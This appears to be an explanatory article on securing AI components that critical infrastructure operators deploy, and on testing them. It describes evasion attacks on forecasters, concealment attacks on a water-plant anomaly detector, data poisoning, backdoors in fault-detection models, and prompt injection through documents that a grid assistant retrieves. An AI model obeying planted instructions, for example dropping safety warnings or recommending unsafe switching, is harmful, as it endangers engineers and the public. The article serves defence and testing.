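# How critical infrastructure operators secure the AI systems they deploy

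## What is an AI component in critical infrastructure, and who secures it?

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose disruption would seriously harm the public: energy, water, health care, finance, transport and communications. An operator is the organisation that runs one of these services and is responsible for keeping it available, such as a national grid company, a city water department or a single hospital. Operators have long used statistical models for jobs such as forecasting demand. Many now also use machine learning, in which software learns rules from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Some also provide their staff with assistants that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

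An AI component is a learned model that forms part of an operator's systems, together with the data, software and connections it needs. Securing the model alone is not enough. A good demand forecaster gives bad forecasts if its weather feed stops or somebody tampers with the feed, and an operator who examined only the model would find nothing wrong.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is now entering the core functions of infrastructure faster than the safeguards for it are. They compare the present with the 1990s, when American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and became exposed to cyber threats that they still struggle with.

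### Office computers and control systems

Operators run both information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT handles office work such as email, billing and customer records. OT consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, including the controller that opens a valve and the screens in a control room. Engineers often arrange the two in levels, using the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators sit at Level 0, local controllers at Level 1, supervisory systems at Levels 2 and 3, and business networks at Levels 4 and 5. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to this guidance, predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, and language models at Levels 4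 and 5, sometimes on data that the operator exports from OT.

A water works cannot stop pumping to try out a patch, so OT staff get few, short windows in which to test or change anything. They also keep equipment for decades. Much of it lacks standard data formats, as CISA notes, so adding a model often means adding converters and network links, and each new link is a possible way in for attackers. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, points out that a drop of 0.2 hertz on a 60-hertz grid is a major event that a carelessly built model could treat as noise. It also gives the case of a battery controller that has to respond within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive, which makes the model useless for the job however accurate it is.

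Safety in OT means protecting people from physical harm, such as drowning, burns or chlorine exposure. Security means keeping information and information systems confidential, intact and available. The two can conflict, and safety comes first, even ahead of continuous service. For example, Californian utilities deliberately cut power in high wind and drought because a live line could start a wildfire. An AI component in that setting has to follow the same order of priorities, so it can't be designed solely to maintain service.

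### Three kinds of component, and what each can change

A predictive model takes in measurements and returns a number or a label. Its standard use is forecasting electricity demand. The utility trains a model on years of past demand and weather, often using a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network suited to time series. The model learns daily and seasonal patterns and forecasts demand for the next hour or day. Staff or scheduling software then decide which power stations to run and how much capacity to hold in reserve. The forecast doesn't control equipment directly, but if it is too low, the grid can enter the evening peak with too little generation ready, and in the worst case the operator has to disconnect customers. This can happen without an attacker. Stewart and colleagues observe that a data centre's demand follows its computing load rather than the weather or the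 hour, so a model trained on older years can become inaccurate.

Some predictive models run much closer to the machinery. Certain modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that control a pump or a production line, can run a lightweight model to balance loads or hold a safe state. The model's output may then move equipment with no person in between.

A language-model assistant takes a question and returns text. Southern California Edison, a large utility, built one called Project Orca for the engineers who look after its telecommunications network. They use it to look up devices and work through fault tickets. Orca uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the utility's own manuals and data for relevant passages, then passes them to the language model as the basis for an answer.

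The assistant's output changes the physical world only when somebody acts on it, which is weaker protection than it sounds. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a scenario in which a transmission operator uses a supplier's assistant to sort incidents. An attacker alters a document that the assistant retrieves, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like correct procedure. A tired engineer under time pressure accepts it. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires nothing more unusual than a searchable document store and a tired engineer. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

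An agent is a model that chooses and carries out steps by calling other software. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which oversees most of the state's grid, uses agents to review planned outages. Before a company takes a line or a generator out of service for maintenance, it files a request, and reviewers check that the rest of the grid can cope. In 2025 Stewart and colleagues described a pilot of an AI assistant for this work. A year later Khuhro wrote in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a multi-agent version was live. He is a senior vice-president at OATI, which supplies the system.

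CAISO's reviewers receive more than 700 new outage requests a day from across much of the western United States. According to Khuhro, one agent analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and writes a report. Another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts, and others start when an event triggers them. Reviewers make the final decision, and Khuhro mentions no agent that can open a breaker. The agents can still affect the grid by influencing what reviewers approve. If the nightly report misses a conflict between two outages, a reviewer may approve both, and the remaining lines may carry more than they should. Khuhro reports how fast the agent works but not how often it misses conflicts, which an outside reader would most want to know.

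An agent with write access to control software would carry different risks, because its output would be a command. A simple predictive model that controls a valve can do more harm than a sophisticated assistant that can only write text. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and warns that a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room notices it.

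### Where AI already sits in electric utilities

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, has mapped AI use in more detail for electricity than for any other sector. Stewart and colleagues describe three ways a utility acquires AI. It can build a model itself, buy a product that contains one, or install field devices that contain one, such as smart meters. Many utilities do all three. These routes can also overlap. Dairyland Power Cooperative, an operator, has become a supplier too by offering other rural cooperatives VoltWrite, the private generative AI platform it built. Itron is adding NVIDIA processors to a metering platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run at the meter.

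The white paper lists products on sale in July 2025, from vendors including GE Vernova, Schneider Electric and Siemens, for forecasting, predicting equipment failure, locating faults, managing outages and watching control networks for intruders. Most of the references for the list are the vendors' own pages, so it is better evidence of what utilities can buy than of what they run. Its evidence of results is weaker. The white paper reports that an AI system at Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure, has prevented 536 outages and saved over 48,000 outage minutes. The figures come from the trade press, and any count of prevented outages depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the system.

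A second piece of work from the laboratory deals with the big software platforms that control rooms depend on. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* covers systems for real-time monitoring and control, for managing the transmission grid, for tracking outages, for running the local distribution network, and for coordinating small resources such as solar panels and batteries. The laboratory sorts products into four levels:

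- *traditional*: no evidence of AI;
- *emerging*: the vendor has AI functions planned or in development;
- *hybrid*: the product connects to an outside application that supplies the AI;
- *native*: the AI is embedded in the product's core.

A buyer can use these labels to see where the AI sits, but not to judge whether it works. The laboratory used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to gather vendors' public claims and had its own experts review the results, but it warns that it did not independently test the claims. Idaho National Laboratory's *Energy Management Systems (EMS) AI/ML Software Landscape* (2026), the table for transmission-grid software, has columns for accuracy, false alarms and cybersecurity, but it also cautions users to verify critical information before relying on it for decisions.

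The native and hybrid levels matter for security because a utility can acquire an AI component without ever deciding to adopt AI. It may have chosen its outage management system years ago and received new versions since then under a maintenance contract. If the vendor adds a model to the next version, the utility gets it by installing the update. CISA reports that some OT devices already come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. It urges operators to require in their contracts that suppliers give explicit details of such features, and it wants operators to control when the features are on or off.

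The consequences of an attack on an AI component depend on what the component is used for. Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of ten kinds of successful attack on machine learning for each grid application, using criteria that included the size and length of the outage, danger to life, damage to equipment, and cost. Predicting maintenance needs ranked lowest, locating faults moderate to high, and autonomous control of the grid highest. These rankings are expert judgement, and Stewart and colleagues caution that a use they call moderate could be high at another utility. Refusing to use AI is not always the cautious choice, either. They also rated the consequences of going without it, and gave fault detection a "high" because slower discovery of fallen lines means longer outages and more fires.

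### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI for defence

People often confuse attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. Somebody who feeds false sensor readings to a demand forecaster is attacking AI. Somebody who uses a language model to write a convincing email to a control-room engineer is using AI to attack, and the target may be a utility that has no AI. A utility that trains a model to spot strange traffic on its control network is using AI for defence. Securing the AI that operators deploy means protecting it from the first kind of attack. The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and testing a forecaster, for example, will not stop a phishing email.

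According to Industrial News' *AI can significantly improve grid management reports DOE*, the US Department of Energy divided AI risks more finely into unintentional failures of AI, attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. For an operator, unintentional failures and supply-chain compromise belong with attacks against AI, because in all three cases the operator's own component goes wrong and the operator has to notice. A defensive model that detects intruders is also an AI component, and an attacker who can fool it can get in undetected, so it needs the same checks as the forecasting model.

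### Who does what

Between the first training run and the control room, a model may pass through four sets of hands.

| Party | What it does | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and releases new versions | Which equipment the output will end up affecting |
| Product supplier | Builds the model into a product and ships updates | How the developer trained the model; how each customer uses the product |
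| Integrator | Connects the product to the operator's data, networks and user accounts | The inside of the model |
| Operator | Decides what the component may do, runs it, and deals with failures | Training data, model internals, changes upstream |

One company can fill several of these roles, and a utility that builds its own forecaster from scratch fills all of them. More often the roles are split among companies, and problems arise where one company's work meets another's. Stewart and colleagues note that some suppliers know utilities and are adding AI, while others are AI specialists who see a market in utilities. If the parties do not all understand what the utility needs, the finished product may fall short on safety or reliability even if each does its own part competently. Stewart and colleagues also list liability as an open risk, because it may be unclear whether the manufacturer,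 the AI vendor or the utility has to pay when an AI-enabled device causes an event on the grid.

CISA asks operators to settle these roles explicitly with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator, much as customers and providers divide responsibility for cloud services. An operator can contract out tasks but still bears the consequences, because when the water supply fails the public will call the water company, not the firm that trained the model. The operator is also best placed to do local evaluation, which means testing the component on its own data and in its own conditions. A supplier can show that a forecaster works in general, but the operator has to either test it on its own network, with its old sensors, or trust that it will work there.

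### From test bed to blind reliance

The most careful operators test systematically, with planned, documented and repeated checks under normal and hostile conditions, before and during use. Stewart and colleagues describe larger utilities that have their own test beds, work with research institutions and build several checks into the adoption of anything new. Stewart and colleagues recommend first running a new component in "shadow mode" for some months, so that staff can compare its suggestions with their own decisions at no risk. The component then makes recommendations for a person to approve, and acts alone only later, if at all. Their example of a threshold for letting it act alone is a pilot in which 99% of recommendations prove correct. That threshold may be too low, because at the volume of CAISO's outage desk, a 1% error rate would mean about seven wrong recommendations every day.

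Operators who are further along think about the risk in a structured way but do not test much. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) offers utilities of any size a five-step self-assessment, from identifying a business need to choosing engineering controls. A utility may stop after the first phase, which a group can finish in a single session and which covers the consequences of failure but not the engineering controls. The self-assessment is a sensible way to decide where to be careful, but a utility can fill in every worksheet without testing the model on any hostile inputs.

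At the far end, the operator accepts the supplier's model unchanged. Stewart and colleagues associate this end with smaller utilities, which have little room to experiment and too little bargaining power to get a product changed. Many adopt AI tools anyway so as not to miss the savings. Lighter regulation also lets them move faster. *Navigating United States Standards and Regulation for Digital Energy Systems*, another report from the laboratory, notes that mandatory cyber standards protect the bulk grid but often do not cover local distribution equipment. This account of small utilities is plausible but partly extrapolated, because the white paper's evidence is mostly about their move to cloud services, and Stewart and colleagues write only that the same is "likely" for AI.

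Operators also face shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools that the organisation has neither approved nor recorded. An engineer who pastes a fault log into a public chatbot has brought a third-party model into the operator's work without the knowledge of anyone responsible for security. CISA tells operators, some of whom will never have checked before, to inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them.

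## How can an AI component be attacked or fail?

An attacker can alter the input to a trained model (an evasion attack) or corrupt the data used to train it (data poisoning). A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the material a language model processes. Models can also fail without an attack, and control-room staff may not be able to tell at first whether an attack caused the problem.

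### Evasion: false inputs to a sound model

Suppose an attacker can't touch a utility's demand forecaster but can alter the weather data on their way to it. The attacker works out which readings the forecast depends on most, shifts them in whichever direction makes the forecast worse, and keeps each shift too small for anyone to notice. The model then works as designed on false numbers. In general form, the attacker looks for

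$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the true input, *δ* the attacker's change to it, *f* the model, *y* the correct answer and *L* a measure of the error. The bound *ε* is the largest change the attacker will risk. If *ε* is one degree, the attacker can change each temperature reading by up to one degree and looks for the combination of changes that causes the largest error.

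Small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large change in its output when they all push it in the same direction. For example, a forecast might rise by 1 megawatt for every degree on each of the last 72 hourly temperature readings. Random errors of one degree would mostly cancel out and typically move the forecast by 8 or 9 megawatts, while adding one degree to every reading would move it by 72 megawatts.

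An attacker targeting a forecasting model can't yet know the correct answer, so they need a substitute for it, such as the model's forecast from clean data. How well they can choose a change to the inputs depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know the model's internals and can calculate how sensitive it is to every input. In a black-box attack, they can't see the internals and may have to estimate the sensitivities by submitting inputs and comparing the outputs.

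### What physics rules out

Much of the early work on evasion dealt with images, where an attacker can alter any pixel. But readings from a grid or a water works have to be physically possible and consistent with each other. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked a model that forecasts German electricity prices. The changes they calculated sometimes resulted in solar power at night or negative demand. They removed those changes because anyone would spot them, and in some cases this eliminated a large part of the attack.

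A water tank gives a stricter check. Its volume can change only by what flows in less what flows out:

$$\Delta V = (Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

If flow meters show 50 cubic metres an hour entering a water tank and 40 leaving, the tank must gain 10 cubic metres in an hour. An attacker who overfills the tank while reporting a constant level therefore has to falsify a flow reading as well, and that reading has to agree with pump and pressure readings further along the pipe. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses such mass balances to help detect anomalies in water systems. The experiments include, as a negative control, a data set from heating loops, where the balances do not apply.

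No such law protects a forecaster's weather feed. A temperature two degrees too high is still plausible, so the operator would have to compare the feed with a second weather service to notice the error.

### Experiments on power and water models

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) introduced the method for fooling a water plant's anomaly detector. More recent work has concentrated on forecasting models. Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, attacked a water-demand model built for a Spanish supply network. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, attacked demand forecasts that a utility would use to restore power after a blackout.

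| Experiment | Model and data | What the attacker knows and can change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | Anomaly detector; WADI, a water-distribution test bed in Singapore | Full knowledge of the detector; 4 of 82 sensors | Flags 68% of attack time | Flags 12% |
| Homaei and colleagues | Water-demand forecaster; Spanish supply network | Full knowledge; past consumption and temperature | Average error 24.4% | 32.8% |
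| Chao and colleagues | Electricity-demand forecaster; US homes and commercial buildings | Can query the model but not see inside; 10 weather entries | Only the increase reported | Mean squared error up by 0.10 to 2.26, depending on the building |
| Kortmann and Cramer | Electricity-price forecaster; German market, November 2024 | Full knowledge; all inputs | Flexible factory saves 3.2% to 8.3% of its power cost | Keeps about 90% of the saving |

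The water-plant detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. It raises an alarm when the readings it receives differ too much from its reproduction. When attackers made no attempt to evade it, it flagged about two-thirds of the attack time. Erba and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew nothing about the detector's internals and could tamper only with the sensors connected to one controller. The detector then flagged only 36% of the attack time.

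They compared this with replay, in which the attacker sends the control room normal readings recorded on an earlier day. Replay worked almost perfectly for an attacker who controlled every sensor. On a second, simulated water network with 43 sensors, the attacker needed to control at least 40. With fewer, replay set off more alarms than no concealment, because the recorded readings didn't match the live ones from the other sensors. The physical relations between sensors can therefore expose an attacker who replays readings from only some of them, but not one who has learned those relations.

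The share of attack time flagged may understate a detector's usefulness, since a single alarm may be enough to send an engineer to look. A live trial partly addresses this concern. The researchers ran the detector on the working test bed and manipulated the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were. However, the attacker in that trial could alter every sensor's readings, and the researchers simulated the false readings instead of breaking into the network to plant them. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) later applied the method to defence, using altered attack records from SWaT, a water-treatment test bed, to train more robust detectors. This requires recorded attacks, which most water works will not have.

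The Spanish result is less dramatic than it looks, because the forecaster was already wrong by a quarter on average before the attack, and anyone who relied on it must have kept a margin for that. The attack was subtle, changing each input by no more than about 1% of its range. But Homaei and colleagues measured only the effect on the forecast, so their experiment doesn't show whether a tank would have run dry.

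Chao and colleagues traced the effect of forecast errors on the physical network. They simulated a local grid that recovers from a blackout as four separate islands, and attacked the forecasts at seven points. One island recovered completely. In another, four altered weather entries made the restoration plan unworkable, and about 81% of the island's demand remained without power.

A forecast error of less than 1% caused that failure. The attacked forecast was 2,822 kilowatts, and real demand was 2,844. At an earlier stage, the same island had absorbed a gap of 21 kilowatts because its balancing units could still use their full output. Later, they could change output only in limited steps. The simulation assumed that the forecast was accurate apart from the attack. Real demand forecasts often miss by more than 1%, so a plan with reserves this thin would fail quite often even without an attack.

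Kortmann and Cramer explain why forecast error is a poor measure of harm. They studied factories that shift production to the hours when electricity is cheap. One attack made the price forecast as wrong as possible, and another reversed the day's prices so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first caused errors two to three times as large but cost the factory less, because a production schedule depends on which hours are cheapest, and a forecast that is too high by the same amount all day does not change that order. When the changes were small enough to escape notice, even the second attack cost the factory only a tenth of its 8.3% saving, or less than 1% of the bill.

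An attack that gets past a detector may still do no harm. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) examined the altered inputs that a detector for energy forecasters missed, and about 30% of them did not make the forecast worse. The count is small, though. In the two data sets the paper details, four of the 15 missed inputs were harmless and the other 11 had an effect.

### Data poisoning: a corrupted history

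Utilities retrain their forecasting models as new data arrive, so an attacker can also break into the store of past demand readings and change some of them. The model learns from the altered readings at the next retraining. From then on, it gives wrong forecasts even when every live input is correct.

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests the effect of tampering with past readings on a standard regression model for electricity demand, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. The simulated attacker picks a random share of the readings and raises each by a set percentage. For example, raising one reading in five by 10% lifts the historical average by 2%, and a model fitted to that data will forecast roughly 2% too high. The utility then pays for generation it doesn't need. Lowering the readings is more dangerous, because the forecast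 is then too low.

Poisoning can also affect models that recommend actions. Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading a line. Researchers are training neural networks to approximate the answer quickly. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah (2025) poisoned the training data of three such designs, one of which repairs the network's answer afterwards. Such a repair can bring an answer back within the grid's limits, but the repaired answer may still be expensive.

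If crude data poisoning makes a forecast exceed actual demand week after week, someone should notice. But they may blame the weather or a closed factory, and if they retrain the model on the same corrupted history, the error will come back.

### Backdoors: a model that behaves until told otherwise

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model stays accurate on clean data. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as an unusual pattern in the readings, and pairs them with the output the attacker wants. The model learns to give that output when the trigger appears, and learns its normal task from the rest of the data. Thapa and colleagues point out that such a model can pass standard validation if the test data don't contain the trigger, so the utility may install it. The attacker can then produce the planted output by making the trigger appear in the live readings.

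Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted backdoors in models that find faults on a power network. They report success with 10% of the training data poisoned. For a utility with five years of records, that would be six months' worth, which an outsider would struggle to insert unnoticed. A contractor who prepares the training set would find it much easier, and an operator that buys its model may get one that someone in the supply chain has already backdoored.

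*Mind the Intention* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on forecasts used to operate local distribution networks. It reports that training the model to produce a particular false forecast does not necessarily increase the network's losses. To do real damage, the attacker has to design the backdoor around the decisions based on the forecast. This agrees with Kortmann and Cramer's finding on evasion, and it means that a serious attacker needs to understand the operator's business as well as its model.

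### Prompt injection: instructions in the reading matter

In an assistant such as Southern California Edison's Orca, the language model receives both the engineer's question and the retrieved passages as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish material to use from instructions to follow.

An attacker can exploit this by planting a sentence in one of those documents, such as an instruction to leave out a safety warning. The sentence has no effect until an engineer asks an ordinary question and the search software retrieves the passage. The model then follows the planted instruction, and the engineer sees only the answer. If the model is an agent, the instruction may also lead it to call other software.

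Planting a false fact is even simpler. If somebody changes a voltage limit in a manual, the assistant can repeat the wrong limit without following any instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss the change, because the altered limit still looks like an ordinary number. CISA lists prompt injection as a risk specific to AI, and adds that ordinary measures such as access control and auditing still apply. These measures may be the main protection for a document store, because they determine who can change the manual.

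### Failure with no attacker

A model drifts when its operating conditions stop resembling its training data. The data centres that upset demand forecasts are one example, and CISA adds that changes to a production process can have the same effect. Sensor readings can also shift: *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* reports that the normal readings of SWaT's chemical analysers moved by as much as 18 standard deviations between records. A detector trained on the old readings would flag the new normal readings as extreme anomalies. The experiment left those channels out of the detector's training, which avoids the false alarms but means the detector misses anything that only the analysers would reveal.

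CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to needless shutdowns and further human error. In the Singapore test bed, Erba and colleagues ran their detector for seven hours while nothing was wrong, and it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. At that rate a plant would have about seven a day, and staff who investigated them all would probably be slower to respond to a real alarm.

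Language models can also invent answers. They generate text that is likely given the text they have processed, and likely text isn't always true. If the manual has no setting for a particular relay, the assistant may still supply a plausible one. CISA notes that these models usually include some randomness by design, so the same question can get different answers. This makes a bad answer hard for investigators to reproduce. If the assistant cites its sources, the engineer can check an answer by opening them.

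People under pressure often accept what a machine recommends without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. It is much older than language models, but Thapa and colleagues argue that persuasive answers make it harder for staff to judge when to trust the machine. CISA describes a slower effect, in which staff who rely on AI lose the skills to run equipment manually. Operators often count on a person to catch the model's mistakes, but that person may get worse at it the longer the model performs well.

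### The grid assistant, from corrupted source to switching action

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which prompt injection or a false document causes an assistant to mislead a tired grid engineer, who relies on it too much. Some steps in this scenario have much more evidence behind them than others.

1. *The attacker corrupts a source.* This could be a document the assistant retrieves, a model update or the channel that delivers documentation. It takes an ordinary intrusion, and intruders have altered files for as long as there have been networks.
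2. *The assistant retrieves the corrupted passage.* This follows from how retrieval works. An operator could confirm it on its own system with a harmless test document.
3. *The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action in the language of correct procedure.* Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection on general-purpose assistants. Whether it would work on a grid assistant, with its own documents and restrictions, is a separate matter, and the scenario comes with no measurement.
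4. *The engineer accepts the recommendation.* Automation bias is real, but the scenario gives no rate at which trained grid engineers accept bad switching advice from a language model. This step is a reasonable guess.
5. *The action puts neighbouring equipment under stress, and other tools reuse the same wrong information, which slows recovery.* This is conjecture. The outcome depends on the state of the grid that day, and an interlock or a colleague who checks the order could stop it. Thapa and colleagues themselves call the evidence on how AI failures spread between systems comparatively sparse.

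An attack that depends on five uncertain steps is still worth worrying about because it can be repeated. If each step worked half the time, one attempt would succeed about 3% of the time. But the corrupted document stays in the store until somebody finds it, and every question that retrieves it is another attempt.

### Would a real attacker have the access?

These experiments arguably give the attacker advantages that real attackers seldom have. Homaei and colleagues, and Kortmann and Cramer, assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Someone who has stolen the model from inside a utility may well have easier ways to cause trouble than slightly altering a forecast.

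The objection is a good one for forecasters, though not conclusive. The attack that Chao and colleagues describe doesn't require a stolen model. They point out that weather data often come from outside services over channels without strong authentication, and that utilities increasingly run forecasters on cloud platforms, where an outsider might be able to query them. Tampering with weather data is plausible for many utilities, but outside queries are much less plausible because a forecaster that serves only the control room doesn't accept them. An attacker who can send enough queries can also build a working copy of a model, as Thapa and colleagues note, and then use white-box methods on the copy, but this too depends on query access.

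The objection is weaker for anomaly detectors. Anyone who needs to hide from one is already interfering with the plant, and has probably gained control of some of its communications. Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker sends no queries, since they might set off an alarm. On the Singapore data, 16 hours of recorded normal operation were enough for it to reduce the share of attack time flagged to 24%, although this attacker could alter every sensor. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges, fed false sensor readings to the people watching them. It had no machine-learning detector to fool, but it shows that at least one attacker had this kind of access and used it to hide the sabotage.

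Water treatment plants may be easier for attackers to get into than nuclear plants. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) surveys real incidents and published vulnerabilities and finds water treatment systems highly exposed. It also simulates an attacker who learns how a fluoride-dosing process responds, changes the dose and hides the change. The survey is evidence that intruders can get in, but the paper only simulates the later steps, which require patience and some knowledge of process engineering.

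Attacks on language-model assistants need the least access. The attacker only needs a way to place text where the assistant will read it, not access to the model or any sensor. If the assistant reads suppliers' bulletins or contractors' fault tickets, people outside the operator can already place text there.

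## What does systematic testing involve, and what can it show?

An operator can look for weaknesses in an AI component in nine stages. Staff start by listing what they have, and they test again after every update. Each stage can reveal some problems and miss others.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Forgotten data feeds and dependencies | Whether anything on the list works | Staff time, contracts, network diagrams |
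| Threat model | Which inputs an attacker could reach, and the likely harm | Attacks nobody in the room thought of | Modellers, network engineers and control-room staff |
| Local evaluation | Poor accuracy on the operator's own data | Conditions absent from the records | A data scientist and several years of records |
| Rare-condition tests | Bad output in extreme weather or when data go missing | Extremes nobody imagined | Engineers who know past emergencies; altered or simulated data |
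| Adversarial testing | Weakness to the attacks tried | Better attacks and untried triggers | Somebody with attack skills; an isolated copy of the component |
| Parallel running | Late data, broken links, errors on live data | Seasons outside the trial; over-reliance by staff | A second live system and daily comparison |
| Staged release | How staff use the output | Problems that appear only at full scale | A quick way back to the old system |
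| Monitoring | Drift and sudden changes | Hidden behaviour that nobody has triggered yet | Alarms, and people to respond to them |
| Retesting | Faults that an update introduces | Whatever the original tests missed | Saved tests that run automatically |

A hypothetical regional grid operator, whose demand peaks at 20,000 megawatts, wants to replace an old statistical forecast with a neural network that its own staff have trained. Every morning the network uses past demand and an outside service's temperature forecasts to predict demand for each hour of the next day. The operator holds 1,000 megawatts of generation in reserve against forecast error, so it counts a day as a failure if demand exceeds the forecast by more than that in any hour. The 1,000-megawatt figure and the acceptance thresholds below are illustrative, and a real operator would set its own.

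### Inventory and threat model

The inventory covers everything the forecast depends on, including the weather feed, the demand records, the holiday calendar, the retraining software and every account that can change one of them. It also covers what depends on the forecast, such as the software that schedules power stations. Suppose the staff find that the old forecast they planned to keep as a backup uses the same weather service. One bad feed could spoil both forecasts, and an accuracy test would not have shown that risk.

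The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), data that nobody used to consider sensitive may need better security and a backup once critical decisions depend on it.

A threat model sets out who might attack, what they could change and what harm would follow. An intruder at the weather service could alter the temperatures sent to the forecaster, and a contractor who prepares the demand records could poison the training data. Outsiders can't query this forecaster, so the staff give attacks that rely on queries low priority. They limit temperature changes in their attack tests to 2 degrees, because the operator rejects any temperature that differs by more than that from a second weather service's figure, so a larger change would be noticed.

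Testing should also include ordinary break-ins. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, warn about AI systems with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. They work for PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia.

### Local evaluation on past days

The staff test the network on past days, giving it only the information available on the morning of each forecast. They use the temperature forecast issued at the time, because the temperatures measured later would make the network look better than it could be in use. They test every sixth day over five years, which gives about 300 test days spread evenly across the week. For each year, they retrain the network on earlier data only. Splitting the records at random by hour would make the test too easy, because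 the network might train on 3 p.m. and be tested on 4 p.m. of the same day.

The illustrative thresholds are an average error below 2.5%, a lower error than the old forecast's, and no failure days. The third is necessary because a few large errors barely change an average. If the network's forecasts were off by 10% in the 20 most important hours of a year, those hours would add only about 0.02 percentage points to its average error.

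PJM tried models that read outage tickets and predict whether new transmission equipment is about to go live. Few tickets involve new equipment. If only 2 in 100 did, a model that always answered "no" would be 98% accurate but miss every case. Walter and colleagues therefore weighed false alarms against missed cases, and XGBoost gave the best balance. PJM still left the job to people because the text needed too much preparation, which also differed between companies.

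Bad records can make both models and tests unreliable. ERCOT considers much of its own data incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. It also found that faulty input data caused most pricing anomalies in its market, and that some problems could go undetected for over six months. Staff who test a forecast against such records might reject a good one because the recorded demand is wrong.

### Rare and extreme conditions

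When a winter storm struck Texas in February 2021, electricity demand reached 69 gigawatts. The typical winter peak was 57 gigawatts and the official extreme case was 67, according to *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. An operator that tested a forecasting model only up to the official extreme would have stopped 2 gigawatts short of actual demand.

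The example operator can remove the worst cold spell from the training data, retrain the network and use it to forecast demand during that spell. This is a fair test because staff can compare the forecast with actual demand. They can also lower the input temperatures to 5 degrees below the record, but there is no record of demand in such cold. An engineer can only judge whether the forecast is plausible, for instance whether demand keeps rising as the temperature falls.

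Some models fail that check because of how they are built. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups and gives one answer for each group, so its forecast stays flat below the coldest temperatures in its training data. Several of the models that ERCOT averages to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads use decision trees. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a separate neural network.

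The staff should also run a test with the weather feed cut off. If the software silently reuses yesterday's temperatures, the forecast will look normal until the weather changes.

Engineers can sometimes generate examples of rare conditions. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026), an opinion column based largely on conversations with suppliers, describes computer-generated snow scenes used to train drones to inspect power lines after a storm. This allows training without waiting for a storm, but an operator would still want to test the drones on real snow, since the generated scenes may lack whatever makes real ones difficult.

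### Adversarial testing

The staff now attack an isolated copy of the forecaster. Since they trained the network themselves, they can calculate which temperature changes lower the evening forecast most. They let each temperature change by up to 2 degrees and accept a forecast drop of at most 500 megawatts, which is half the reserve and leaves the other half for ordinary error.

Suppose the worst attack the testers find lowers the forecast by 700 megawatts, so the forecaster fails the test. They may be able to fix this without changing the network. If they average the temperatures from both weather services, an attacker who controls one service can shift the average only half as far, and the drop shrinks to roughly 350 megawatts.

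To test for data poisoning, operators lower some readings in a copy of the demand records, retrain the model on that copy and see whether their routine checks stop the bad version before release. This tests the staff's procedures as much as the model.

Testing a system only with weak attacks can make it seem more secure than it is. An operator that tried only unconcealed attacks on the water-plant detector that Erba and colleagues tested would have thought the detector was fairly good.

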